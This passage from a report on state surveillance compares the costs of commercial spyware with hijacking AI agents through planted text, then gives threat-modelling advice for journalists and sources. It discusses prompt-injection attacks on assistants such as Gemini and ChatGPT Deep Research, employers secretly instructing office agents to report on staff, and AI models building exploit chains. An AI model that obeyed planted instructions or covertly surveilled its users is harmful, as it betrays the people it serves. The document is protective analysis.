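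When WhatsApp's owner, Meta, sued NSO, an NSO executive testified that between 2018 and 2020 European governments paid a "standard price" of $7 million to hack 15 devices at a time, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel’s NSO ordered to pay Meta $168 million for using WhatsApp*. Hacking phones outside the customer's country cost another $1 million or $2 million.

Two offers from Intellexa, which sells Predator, have also leaked. *Predator Premium National System* is a commercial proposal dated February 18, 2021, and SecurityWeek reported on a smaller package in 2022. Both offers limit the number of successful infections and the number of devices watched at once.

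| Offer | Price | Devices at once | Price per place | Infections included | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSO, 2018–2020 | $7 million | 15 | $467,000 | No figure in the testimony | The Times of Israel |
| Candiru, leaked by 2021 | €16 million | 10 | €1.6 million | Unlimited attempts | Citizen Lab |
| Intellexa, February 2021 | €13.6 million | 20 | €680,000 | 400 | Intellexa |
| Intellexa, 2022 | €8 million | 10 | €800,000 | 100 | SecurityWeek |

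The NSO figure is the best evidence of what governments paid, because an executive gave it in court. The others are asking prices, and buyers may have paid less. All four figures are at least four years old.

The 2021 Intellexa proposal also lists prices for some of the later stages. The implant in the basic package would not survive a restart, and one that did cost an extra €2.4 million. The package included 400 infections, and a customer could buy 100 more for €900,000, or €9,000 each. If each reinfection counted toward the limit and 20 targets restarted their phones once a week, the 400 infections would run out in 20 weeks. After the first year, maintenance cost €3.4 million a year, or 25% of the contract price. The customer had to provide its own cloud services, web domains and the chain of servers that hid its identity.

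### What exploits cost on their own

Some brokers buy exploits from the people who find them and resell them to governments or their suppliers. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* collects brokers' public price lists as of early 2026. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offered $5 million to $7 million for a chain of exploits that takes over an iPhone without the user clicking anything, and $5 million for one that does the same on Android. For one-click chains that start in a phone's browser, it offered $2 million to $3.5 million.

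Brokers pay these prices, and their customers presumably pay more. TrendAI, a security company that buys flaws and reports them to developers, notes that the top prize for a phone exploit chain in its hacking contests was $250,000. Researchers accept less there partly because they know the developer will fix the flaw.

Phone exploits had been getting more expensive. Zerodium, another broker, last advertised $2 million for an iPhone zero-click chain. In 2023, SecurityWeek reported that Crowdfense seemed to pay up to $3 million, while the Russian broker Operation Zero was offering $20 million. Operation Zero's chief executive thought its rivals were paying more than the prices on their outdated lists, so the rise may be less steep than it looks.

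### A simple model of the cost

The average cost of watching one person is roughly

F/N + a/p + r + qL

where:

- F is the fixed cost, such as a spyware licence, and N is the number of people the state watches with it.
- a is the cost of one attempt to get in, and p is the chance that it succeeds.
- r is the running cost for each person, mostly staff time.
- q is the chance that watching this person exposes the operation, and L is what exposure would cost the state.

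The second term is a/p because a state with a 1 in 20 chance of success per attempt will need 20 attempts on average. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance and that the state keeps going until it succeeds. If the target doesn't run an agent, a hijacking has a p of zero and can't succeed however much the state spends.

The model also counts every successful intrusion as equally useful, but an operator who pays for Pegasus can switch on a microphone, which someone who hijacks a mail assistant usually can't do. The comparison is therefore fairest for a state that mainly wants stored messages.

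### Working through the Candiru offer

If a government used the basic package to watch the same ten people for a year, the fixed cost would be €1.6 million per person. If it watched each person for a month, it could cover 120 people at about €133,000 each. The table also includes the two extras that increase the number of places. Its figures are based on the assumptions that a customer could buy both extras and that the price covers one year.

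| Package | Total price | Same people all year | One month per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 places | €16 million | €1.6 million each | €133,000 each |
| 25 places | €17.5 million | €700,000 each | €58,000 each |
| 50 places | €23 million | €460,000 each | €38,000 each |

The first 15 extra places cost €100,000 each, including the right to operate in another country. That is a sixteenth of the average price per place in the basic package, so most of the basic price pays for the system itself. Recorded Future's *Tracking Candiru’s DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries* argues that the high cost per deployment puts people with high intelligence value, such as politicians and business leaders, at particular risk. That is probably right for a small customer, but a large customer with an unused place would save almost nothing by not targeting a minor activist.

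Candiru did not limit the number of attempts, so a customer whose attempt failed would lose only staff time and run some risk of discovery. If one officer on €60,000 a year could handle five people at a time, the running cost would be €1,000 per person per month. The salary and workload are invented, but the running cost would have to be more than 100 times higher to match the licence cost in the basic package.

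Exposure could matter much more. Suppose each person's case has a 1% chance of exposing the operation, and that exposure leads the vendor to cut the state off, so the state has to buy another system for €16 million. The last term in the model would then be €160,000 per person, more than the €133,000 share of the licence. That figure is somewhat too high because the state can lose its licence only once. With 120 people in a year, the chance of losing it would be about 70%, and the average loss would be about €93,000 per person. The total would be roughly €227,000 per person.

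Vendors sometimes cut customers off. According to VSquare, NSO ended access for ten government clients after reports of abuse. But many governments deny everything and carry on, as Serbia's has so far, and exposure may do them very little harm. The same spyware could therefore be about 70% more expensive for a government that fears losing its supplier than for one that doesn't.

Buyers also take on risks from the vendor. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) found evidence in leaked training videos that Intellexa could remotely access its customers' Predator systems, including some on the customers' premises. A security service that used Predator might have revealed its targets to Intellexa, a private company. A vendor can also get into financial trouble. NSO defaulted on $500 million of debt after the US government blacklisted it in 2021, according to The Record.

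### The same calculation for an agent

There are far fewer published figures for agents. Researchers have measured how often planted text fools a model and how little it costs someone to write surveillance instructions for an agent they supply, but not what a state would spend on a real operation.

| Stage | Spyware | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | €8 million to €16 million for the leaked packages | Success rates in tests are public. The cost of an attempt is unknown. A supplier is already in. |
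| Staying in | €2.4 million for surviving restarts in Intellexa's 2021 offer | The agent keeps running after a restart. How long an outsider could keep control of it is unknown. |
| Collecting | Included, with some apps as extras | The agent's owner or vendor already pays for this, but it collects only what its permissions allow. |
| Sending data out | The Intellexa customer supplied the servers and domains. | Unknown for a hijacking. A vendor can export records it already holds. |
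| Reading | Staff time, and increasingly the cost of running an AI model | Unknown, though the agent may already have indexed or summarised the data |
| Being exposed | Possible loss of the vendor, and fixes for the exploits used | Unknown. A vendor that notices may fix the flaw for everyone. |

The cost of each attempt probably won't determine which method is cheaper. At the 2.87% success rate that OpenAI measured for GPT-6 Sol, a state would need about 35 attempts on average. Even at €500 of staff time per attempt, which seems a lot for an email, the total would be about €17,400, well below the €58,000 monthly cost per person of the 25-place Candiru package. But real attempts aren't independent, and people whose setup resists the attack might never be worth pursuing this way.

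The bigger unknowns are the cost of finding a working technique, how long the technique lasts and how many of the intended targets it can reach. Vendors took between about seven weeks and four months to fix the four 2025 flaws described earlier. The table shows the most a state could pay for each technique if it had to replace its technique that often and wanted to spend no more per person than it would using the basic Candiru package for one month on each.

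| People it can reach in a year | New technique every four months | New technique every seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 targets | €5.3 million | €2.2 million |
| 12 of the 120 | €530,000 | €215,000 |

Three researchers hijacked Gemini through calendar invitations, which suggests that finding a technique can cost much less than any of these amounts. But they tested it on their own accounts. A state would also need to know which agent a stranger uses and what that agent can access, and to avoid alerting the stranger or the vendor. Spyware would be cheaper if this preparation cost more than a few hundred thousand euros each time and only a tenth of the targets ran a suitable agent.

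The answer could also reverse depending on how often people or vendors notice the attempts. If each attempt had a 1% chance of being noticed, there would be about a 30% chance that somebody noticed at least one of 35. The state might then lose the technique as well as that target. A clever attacker could need fewer attempts, and a better filter could catch many more of them, so the published figures are consistent with hijacking being either much cheaper or much more expensive than spyware.

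Hijacking is probably cheaper for stealing messages once from someone known to use a vulnerable agent. It is much less likely to be cheaper for following a chosen person for months, because the state might have to keep finding new ways into the agent and would get fewer functions for its money.

### A fix can reach everyone at once

A vendor can often fix a flaw in a cloud agent for all its users on the same day, which gives a state less time over which to spread the fixed cost of an attack. In this respect, hijacking agents is less economical than attacking phones that their owners haven't updated. *Russia-Linked Hackers Hit iOS, Android Devices With Exploit Chains via Watering Holes* (Arghire, 2026) describes a large campaign that used known flaws to hack phones in Europe and the United States without a click, through exploits planted on websites the targets were likely to visit.

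Other software also benefits from central fixes. In July 2026, the security company Calif found a flaw in WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, that let an attacker take over someone's account by calling them, even if they didn't answer. According to Calif's *WeWorm* (2026), the company reported the flaw to WeChat's owner, Tencent, on July 24. By August 28, Tencent had blocked the attack for all users with a change to its servers. A spyware vendor that relied on the flaw would have lost the use of it within five weeks of Calif's report.

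Central fixes also depend on the vendor knowing about the problem. The fix times in those examples are counted from when researchers reported the flaw, so a technique that nobody reported could last much longer. And the vendor has no flaw to fix if a state gets chats through a valid legal order, or if an employer tells its own agent to report on staff.

### AI makes spyware cheaper too

If AI makes it cheaper to break into phones, surveillance through agents has to be compared with cheaper spyware. There is now very strong evidence that AI reduces the cost of finding and exploiting security flaws, although much of it concerns computers rather than phones.

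Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes tests in which publicly available models looked for one serious flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Early on, the best model ran for 25 hours at a cost of $350 and didn't find it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and by September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. This tenfold fall in two months is hard to dismiss, even though Xint sells AI security testing and finding one flaw is a long way from having a chain of exploits that takes over a phone.

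Turning a flaw into an exploit has also become cheaper. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that Claude Mythos Preview turned a known Linux flaw into a working exploit in under a day, for less than $2,000. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that researchers at XBOW, a security company, used a public OpenAI model to build an exploit in six days. It combined three Chrome flaws to run code on a Windows computer. Google has fixed all three.

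The results on phones are impressive but narrower. In Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), an unreleased model built five exploit chains, two of which affected phones. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) explains that one of these two let a malicious website read data from other sites the user was signed in to through Safari, such as their email. The other copied photos and other data from a locked Android phone, but only if the attacker had the phone. Developers have fixed the flaws in all five chains.

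Calif's work on WeChat comes closest to what a spyware vendor sells. With AI's help, its team found a flaw and wrote the first exploit in about two days. The attack worked on iPhones and Android phones, but it had to come from an account on the target's friend list, perhaps one the attacker had already taken over. It gave control of the WeChat account, not the whole phone, though Calif says combining it with other flaws could give full control. The account alone might be enough for a state interested in someone whose political life is on WeChat.

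The UK's AI Security Institute tested company networks rather than phones. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. An updated phone is usually much closer to fully hardened than an office network is.

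It is unclear how far cheaper exploits will reduce what governments pay. Documents from Meta's lawsuit, reported in CTech's *Inside NSO's WhatsApp hack*, show that a single WhatsApp flaw helped NSO's customers attack 1,223 targets and earned NSO $40 million in profit, or about $33,000 per target. If NSO had bought the flaw for $7 million, the top price on Crowdfense's recent list, it would have paid about $5,700 per target. On those figures, the exploit would have been a fairly small part of the bill, so making it free would save customers much less than the falling cost of finding flaws suggests. Prices could fall further if AI let more companies compete or let governments do without a vendor.

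AI also helps developers find flaws before states can use them. Anthropic reported 62 serious flaws that Google had fixed by October's version of Chrome. If phone makers fix most of the flaws that are easy to find this way, the remaining ones could become more valuable. The brokers' price lists from early 2026 are too old to show which effect is stronger.

### Reading the data

The time it took to read a phone's contents used to limit surveillance almost as much as the difficulty of getting into the phone. Suppose a phone holds 100,000 messages of 15 words each. An officer reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read them all, so one officer working 2,000 hours a year could read the messages on 20 phones.

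The same messages would come to about two million tokens, the pieces of words that AI companies charge for. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a language model could read them for $10. The officer would still have to check the model's work, since it might miss a coded reference to a meeting or mistake a joke for a plan. But even if checking took five hours per phone, the officer could cover 400 phones a year instead of 20.

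This saving is nearly the same whether the messages come from an implant, a seized phone or an agent's records, so it does little to make agents cheaper than spyware, except during a brief search of an unlocked phone. But it makes reading many more people's messages affordable, so the total amount of surveillance could rise even if nobody hijacks an agent. This would most affect people who were never worth 100 hours of an officer's time, such as an activist's cousin or a junior official who once spoke to a reporter.

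### Many targets run no agent

People whom states already target may be less likely than average to use an assistant that reads their messages, particularly if they have had security training. There are no public figures on how many journalists or activists use one. This is perhaps the most important figure missing from estimates of what hijacking assistants would cost, because if only a tenth of the targets are reachable, the fixed cost per person reached is ten times higher.

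A state might instead monitor a target through the agent of someone the target writes to. This would give it more people to choose from who have a suitable agent, but each would expose only part of the target's conversations, and the state would have to identify the target's contacts. It would also collect the messages of people it had no interest in, which might not deter it.

Going without an agent protects an individual dissident better than it protects a movement. If a state wants the messages of one careful organiser, an agent on somebody else's phone may be useless. If it wants to know what a group of 200 people is planning, it can start with the members whose messages are easiest to get. The average cost of watching those members could be low even though watching the organiser costs as much as before.

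### Which states would save money

A state that already owns good spyware has paid most of the cost. If it isn't using all the infections it has paid for, adding a target costs little, and under Intellexa's 2021 offer another infection cost only €9,000. Mexico reportedly spent more than $60 million on NSO's spyware, according to VSquare, and had one of the highest numbers of victims in the WhatsApp case. A government with that kind of access would gain little from hijacking an assistant that can't listen to a meeting. Hijacking one might interest it more when the target is abroad. NSO charged an extra $1 million or $2 million for foreign phones, and Intellexa's 2021 offer priced foreign numbers at €3.5 million. There is no such charge for using an agent that reads mail in the cloud, so a well-equipped state may be most tempted to try it on exiles.

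A state that can't get spyware of this quality may lack the money or a willing seller. Money is less of an obstacle than the €16 million offer suggests. Recorded Future reports that by 2018 Candiru had $367 million in pending deals with 60 government clients, an average of about $6 million each. Some states have the money but face restrictions on buying. Candiru's offer excluded Russia, China and Iran, although Microsoft later found victims in Iran.

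A poorer state can compare the cost of hijacking agents with the cost of its existing police methods, as well as with Pegasus. Its police can already seize a phone, install cheap consumer spyware on it or use an exploit for a flaw the owner hasn't patched. These methods may all cost less than discovering a new way to hijack an agent, and they also work on people who don't have an agent. Hijacking may be more attractive if the target has left the country and the police can't get hold of the phone, but AI tools might help the state build its own exploits instead.

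The saving is much clearer for a state with legal power over the vendor, if the records it wants already exist. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of requests for content. If other requests had the same chance, the average cost per success would be only 1.2 times the cost of making one request. That cost isn't public, but a routine order for one account very likely costs far less than a place for one target in a spyware system. Many of these states could already order companies to hand over email and backups, so the new saving comes from data that an agent has copied out of apps such as Signal, whose own servers couldn't have supplied it.

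An order to redesign the product can lead to a long and expensive dispute. Britain and Apple have been in dispute over one for almost two years, and a tribunal has yet to decide whether it is lawful. If the state won, it could spread the expense over many later cases. If the vendor withdrew the feature or left the country, the state might get very little for its money. Weakening the product also exposes users whom the state never meant to watch.

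An institution that supplies the agent can watch its own people at the lowest cost, because it has already paid for the agent as an office tool. Researchers spent less than $12 writing effective surveillance instructions, which would be about a quarter of a cent per person in a ministry with 5,000 staff. The institution would also pay for a little computing time to run the reports.

Dealing with the results would cost far more. At the 1% false-report rate used earlier for that ministry, staff would receive about 50 false reports a day. Checking them would take 12.5 hours a day if each took 15 minutes. The ministry could hire two people to do this, or it could save the money by not checking, in which case the innocent clerks would suffer the consequences.

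## Building a threat model for a person at risk

A reporter deciding what to do about her phone needs a threat model based on her own situation, not on average costs. The six questions in EFF's *Your Security Plan* are a good start: what she is protecting, from whom, how bad failure would be, how likely it is, how much trouble she is willing to take, and who her allies are. A newsroom, legal clinic or help desk should also ask which agents can read her conversations and which companies the state can give orders to.

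EFF suggests that some people may want to destroy their list of adversaries once they have finished planning. The same applies to a list of secrets. Nobody should draft either list with an AI assistant, because it would end up in the assistant's records.

### What must stay secret, and for how long

It helps to list specific facts, such as a source's name, a meeting place or a client's legal strategy, because they stay dangerous for very different lengths of time. Suppose, for illustration, that any record of a secret has a 3% chance each year of reaching the state. The risk is about 0.1% for a meeting place that matters for two weeks and about 26% for a source's name that matters for ten years. How long an agent keeps its records can therefore matter as much as who can read them today.

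The list should also show who would suffer if the secret came out. A source often has more to lose than the reporter, so the reporter shouldn't decide alone which risks are acceptable.

### Which state, and what it can do

An exile may have to consider two states, the one they fled and the one they live in. For each, the help desk should ask whether it can detain the person, whether it is known to use spyware, and which companies it can compel to disclose data. A state might have no power over Apple's servers but be able to order a local employer to hand over everything its office AI assistant has logged.

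Schneier (2025), writing in *Crypto-Gram* about threat modelling under authoritarian governments, argues that the US government can almost certainly get the data of a prominent person it targets by name. It can hack their devices, raid their home and compel the companies that serve them to hand over data, but he says it can do this to only a limited number of people.

If he is right, a reporter and her source need different plans. A reporter the state already watches should assume it will eventually find a way into her data, and keep less of it. A source nobody suspects should focus on staying out of the records that investigators would search first after a leak, including the logs of an AI assistant at work.

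### Which agents can read the conversation

The inventory has to cover the person's own devices, their work accounts and the devices of the people they write to. EFF's *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, reviewed in August 2026, recommends checking familiar software as well as new apps. Someone who installed the grammar checker Grammarly years ago may not have noticed that it is now an AI tool that collects much of what they type. Add-ons need a separate check because their privacy practices can differ from those of the main program.

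The answers also depend on where people live, since Apple (2026) gave no timeline for bringing Siri AI to iPhones in the European Union.

EFF suggests testing whether a feature runs on the device by disconnecting from the internet and trying it. The test is useful, but many assistants handle easy requests on the device and send harder ones to a server, so one request working offline doesn't show that the next will stay on the device. Organisations can turn off individual features of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, but can't restrict it to those that run on the device, according to an Apple product manager in the developer forum thread *Apple Intelligence Management*.

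The most common omission from a threat model is probably the other person's phone. If a conversation has a 10% chance of leaking from each phone, and the two risks are independent, the chance of a leak is 19%. If the reporter completely secures her own phone, the chance is still 10%.

### Which routes are realistic

A surveillance route deserves attention if this state could use it against this person and would get useful information from it. For each route, the table lists the first thing to test and the first thing to change.

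| Route | Treat it as realistic if | First change |
|---|---|---|
| A known flaw in the phone | The phone lacks current updates | Update it, or replace it if the maker has stopped updating it |
| Commercial spyware | The state is known to use it, or the person has received a threat notification | Turn on a protective mode and ask for forensic help |
| A hijacked agent | The agent reads text from strangers and can send information out | Remove one of those abilities |
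| A deployer's secret instructions | An employer, school or agency supplied the agent | Keep sensitive work away from it |
| An order to the vendor | The state can enforce one and the vendor can read the records | Stop creating the records |
| A seized phone | Police can detain the person or search their home | Keep less on the phone |
| A correspondent's agent | A contact uses one, or doesn't know | Ask, or talk another way |

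If a phone is months behind on updates, installing them should usually come before any work on agents, such as changing Gemini's settings. The website attacks described in *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) used only flaws that developers had already patched, and fully updated phones were not affected.

### What to change, and what it costs

Turning an agent off gives the clearest result, though the user also has to delete the records it has already kept. Some agents are harder to turn off than others. Before Siri AI came out, EFF found that iPhone users could turn off Apple Intelligence with one setting, but couldn't turn off Siri as completely. Freedom of the Press Foundation warns that Gemini is much harder to remove from Android because Google has built it into so many services.

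Some people would lose a great deal by going without an AI agent. An exile may need one to translate letters from a lawyer, and a reporter with poor eyesight may use one to operate apps that are hard to navigate. Groups with few staff would lose speed. The Human Rights Foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) describes how a Turkish pro-democracy group of twenty people could have an AI draft its annual report in minutes from meeting transcripts and weekly updates. The foundation gives no measurements and is promoting its own agent project, but the benefit is easy to believe. The collected transcripts would also be very useful to the police if they obtained them.

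Limiting the agent's access suits someone who needs only some of its help. They could let it draft messages but not send them, which gives a hijacker one fewer way to get data out. But people misjudge permissions, as Muse users did when notification access exposed their Signal messages. For people at lower risk who use agents, Freedom of the Press Foundation advises against connecting any account whose abuse could seriously harm their reputation.

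Keeping sensitive work on a device without an agent is often the best compromise for a reporter. If an agent saves her five hours a week and a tenth of her work is sensitive, she loses all five hours by giving it up, but only about half an hour by keeping it off the sensitive work. She also has to buy and carry a second phone, which might interest an officer who searches her bag. The separation fails if both devices sync messages through one account, or if she links Signal to the laptop where the agent runs.

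Accepting the risk is reasonable when exposure would do little harm, or when the person can't work without the tool. It is much harder to justify when the harm would fall on a source who hasn't agreed to take that risk.

None of these choices makes a device safe from seizure. Police who unlock a phone may be able to read the data on it, even though people sometimes take "on-device" to mean that nobody else can get the data. This is a concern in the United States too. After a raid on the home of *Washington Post* reporter Hannah Natanson, Shelton discussed how journalists can harden their devices.

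### What protective modes do

Apple's Lockdown Mode restricts features that spyware has used to get into phones. It blocks most message attachments, some web technologies and FaceTime calls from strangers. Citizen Lab found that the mode briefly gave targets real-time warnings of one of NSO's 2022 zero-click attacks, and saw no case of that attack succeeding against a phone with the mode on. In MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked*, Apple and Donncha Ó Cearbhaill of Amnesty say they know of no successful commercial spyware attack on such a phone. This is encouraging, but the mode is meant for very few people, and some infections go unnoticed for years.

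In November 2026, Calif, which had found the WeChat flaw, posted a video of an exploit running on an iPhone in Lockdown Mode. AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) reports that the exploit kept working after a system update. By November 8, Calif had released no technical details and Apple had not responded. Getting an exploit onto a phone remotely is a separate step from running it there, so the video is a poor reason for anyone at risk to turn Lockdown Mode off.

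Lockdown Mode seems to do little about agents. Apple's *Lockdown Mode support* lists no restrictions on Siri, Apple Intelligence or the text of emails. A reporter could turn the mode on and still have an assistant that reads her messages, including text an attacker has planted in her email. If her employer already manages the phone, the employer can still install configuration profiles, which change the phone's settings.

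Lockdown Mode has other drawbacks. Access Now's *Apple Lockdown Mode* recommends it for people who may face sophisticated attacks, but warns that websites can detect its use. Many of the people Access Now helps can't afford an Apple device. EFF's *How to* guide to the mode says it won't protect a phone from someone who physically has it.

Android's Advanced Protection does more to protect a seized phone. According to Google's *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android*, the mode protects a locked phone against access over USB and restarts it after 72 hours without an unlock, which makes the data unreadable until someone enters the code. This would help if police kept a locked phone for weeks, but not if they forced its owner to unlock it. The mode also blocks apps from unknown sources, so it should have stopped the Android version of UltraMob, which came from phishing sites.

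Advanced Protection limits some agents too. Help Net Security's *Google limits Android accessibility API to curb malware abuse* explains that Android's accessibility interface lets an app read the screen and control other apps. When Advanced Protection is on, only verified accessibility tools can use the interface. Screen readers should keep working, but Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* reports that automation tools lose functions. An agent that depends on the interface would presumably lose functions too, even if a disabled user relies on that agent, unless Google classifies it as an accessibility tool.

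Google lists no restriction on Gemini or notification access in this mode. The mode even requires Scam Detection, which automatically monitors chat notifications from supported apps. The extra security is probably worth it for most people at risk, but they should still remove an assistant's notification access separately or hide message text in notifications.

OpenAI designed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode for a different purpose, to stop planted text from making ChatGPT send out private data. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the mode limits web browsing to saved copies of pages and disables agent mode and Deep Research, the tool that researchers hijacked in ShadowLeak. On personal accounts, it also blocks connected apps from reading live data or making changes where this would conflict with its protections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users*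 reports that by June 2026 OpenAI was rolling it out even to free accounts.

The mode leaves gaps that matter for people at risk. ChatGPT can still read planted text and give a wrong answer because of it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps its network access. It's unclear from OpenAI's help page whether the mode covers Dots. In workplaces with managed accounts, administrators decide which apps stay connected. The mode doesn't change memory or the use of chats for training, so it doesn't reduce the records a state could demand.

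| Mode | Spyware | Agents | Seizure and legal orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Lockdown Mode | Blocks features that attackers have used to get in | No listed limit on Siri or Apple Intelligence | Blocks wired connections to a locked iPhone, but not a forced unlock or an order to a vendor |
| Android's Advanced Protection | Blocks unknown apps and some risky web features | Limits agents that use the accessibility interface, but not Gemini or notification access | Protects a locked phone, but not from a forced unlock or an order to a vendor |
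| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | None | Limits what ChatGPT can send out | None |

### Where the published advice differs

Freedom of the Press Foundation gives journalists the firmest rule, which is to avoid AI agents on any device or network that handles highly sensitive information and, wherever possible, to avoid assistants built into the operating system. Taken literally, the rule would also stop a partner from running an agent on a laptop that shares the reporter's home Wi-Fi, which few reporters could enforce. The foundation thinks that Apple Intelligence carries relatively little risk of exposing data to Apple, but that Copilot and Gemini send much more data to servers Microsoft and Google can read.

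EFF advises weighing the risk against the benefit, even for someone documenting human rights abuses. It offers no universal recommendation and endorses no product. It also warns against relying on "temporary" chats, which Gemini keeps for 72 hours and ChatGPT and Claude keep for 30 days.

Access Now puts more of the responsibility on companies and governments. Its *Artificial Insecurity* (2026) criticises WhatsApp for making users turn on protection from Meta's AI separately in every chat. Access Now prefers open tools that respect users' rights, and names MapleAI and Confer, two assistants designed to keep chats private. The Human Rights Foundation argues that activists who refuse AI will fall behind the governments they oppose. Its system lets activists choose between a leading commercial model and a model on protected servers whose operator can't read their prompts.

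But such servers don't protect an agent from planted text. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's rule is the safer default for a help desk that has ten minutes with a frightened caller. EFF's approach is better for someone who depends on an assistant and has time to work out which parts of it they need.

The groups agree much more on advice for sources. In September 2026, SecureDrop's *Warning sources against using AI chatbots* announced new guidance for newsrooms that use SecureDrop, a system for receiving documents anonymously. It warns sources not to use AI chatbots to research a leak or prepare the material, and its instructions also tell them not to use a work computer.

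### A reporter and two sources

Suppose a reporter called Mara is investigating a ministry that paid too much for ambulances. Daniel, who works there, has the invoices. Iris, a former official, can confirm how the ministry chose the supplier. All three live in the ministry's country, whose police have seized reporters' phones and may have spyware. The state can't make foreign technology companies obey its orders.

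The draft has to stay secret only until publication in three weeks, but Daniel's name has to stay secret for at least ten years, so protecting his name comes first.

Mara's phone is two months behind on updates. Her newspaper has given her a laptop with a company agent that reads her mail and shared documents, and she has linked Signal to the laptop. Daniel has no assistant on his own phone, but the ministry has put one on his work computer. Iris has poor eyesight and uses an Android assistant that reads her screen and notifications.

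Mara should update her phone that day and turn on its protective mode. She should unlink Signal from the laptop and keep the invoices off it, though she can still use the company agent for other stories. The newspaper should find out who can read the agent's logs, because the police can order a local newspaper to produce them even if they can't compel the vendor to.

Daniel should keep the whole matter off his work computer. Even an innocent question to the ministry's assistant about old ambulance invoices could put him on a short list of suspects. He should also avoid using a chatbot at home to tidy up the documents.

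Iris doesn't need to know that Daniel exists. If Mara never mentions him to her, no assistant on Iris's phone can reveal him, and leaving him out has no drawback. But Iris is also a source. Her phone could be hard to use without her assistant, so she could try a conventional screen reader for Signal and remove the assistant's access to the screen and notifications. If she can't confirm that this has worked, she and Mara should meet in person.

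### If the state can order the vendors

Now suppose the same state can compel the companies that run Iris's assistant and the newspaper's agent. The phone update and the silence about Daniel remain just as important, but cloud records become much more dangerous.

| Item | The state cannot order the vendors | The state can order the vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Iris's assistant history | Probably safer on a foreign server than on her phone, if an unlocked phone can't open it | Within reach of an order without anyone touching her phone |
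| The newspaper's agent | The police need the newspaper's records | The police may go to the vendor, perhaps without the newspaper knowing |
| Contact with Iris | Signal, if the assistant can't read it | In person, or on devices without an assistant |

If Iris uses Gemini with its default settings, a conversation it saves in December 2026 could still be in her history in June 2028. If she turned the history off, Gemini would keep the conversation for three days, unless an order to preserve her data arrived first. She would be safer if the assistant never read the conversation.

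The newspaper may also have to give up the company agent on its investigations desk, or move that work to computers without one. Limiting the agent to fewer documents would protect against a hijacking and reduce what the vendor holds, but one email naming Daniel would be enough to expose him. If the newspaper expects a legal demand, it should ask a lawyer before deleting logs, since destroying evidence can be a crime.

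### When to look again

EFF recommends setting a date to review the plan. Every three months is a sensible interval for someone whose contacts use AI assistants, because these products change quickly. An inventory made before the summer of 2026 would not have included Muse.

Mara should check again before the scheduled date if she is about to publish, if a leak inquiry becomes likely, or after any threat notification, arrest or border search. She should also check after a new phone, a major system update or a new office assistant, since each can change what agents read, and after any new law on what vendors must hand over. Whenever Iris changes phones, Mara should ask her again, since the assistant's old restrictions may not carry over.

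## What vendors owe people at risk

Mara can update her phone and ask Iris about her assistant, but she can't make that assistant record which messages it has opened. Daniel can't see what the ministry has told his office assistant to report. Only the companies and institutions that make and supply agents can fix either problem. The law requires some protections, vendors have offered others voluntarily, and critics are still asking for the rest. A vendor can withdraw a voluntary protection, as Apple did with its strongest iCloud encryption in Britain, so people at risk need to know whether the law requires the protections they rely on.

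### How Signal blocks assistants

In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Whittaker (2026) announced on November 20 that Signal would stop phones' built-in assistants from capturing its chats. On iOS 27, the app now blocks all screenshots by default, including the preview shown when someone switches apps.

On Android, Signal automatically turns on its screenshot block only when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) explains that on many Android phones other than Google's Pixel, Signal can't tell when a user has tried to take a screenshot, so under a permanent block screenshots would fail without explanation. When the block comes on, a prompt lets the user turn it off, and the prompt then doesn't appear again for 90 days. Cautious users can also turn on the block themselves.

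An agent can read messages without taking a screenshot. Whittaker acknowledges that it might find them in the device's files. Signal's Mac app doesn't block screenshots, because Signal has found no reliable way to do so there.

The new block would probably not have stopped Muse in the Reuters tests, where Muse used notifications on Android and screenshots on a Mac. The block should do more against Siri AI and Gemini, which read the phone's own screen.

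Signal's Windows app has blocked screenshots by default since 2025, so users can't take their own unless they turn the block off. A reporter might want to do that to keep evidence of a threat. When Signal introduced the block, jlund of Signal warned that screen readers and magnifiers might not work properly with it. Anyone who turns it off also exposes the people they write to, who may never find out.

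### What Signal and EFF want

Whittaker wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers an easy, documented way to opt an app out of AI access without making the app worse to use. The opt-out would cover files and notifications as well as the screen. She also wants proper documentation of how agents get and process data, because Signal's developers have spent months investigating Android and iOS to find out. She thinks protected cloud servers solve neither problem, because the company running them still decides how much privacy users get.

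Whittaker's third request concerns agents from other companies, such as Muse, which read apps through deep permissions that people grant during setup. Smalley describes this as a call to stop such agents from accessing data without users' consent. Clearer consent screens would help people who didn't realise they had given Muse their Signal messages, but in her post Whittaker seems to go further and ask for tools that can block an agent even when its user has granted the permission.

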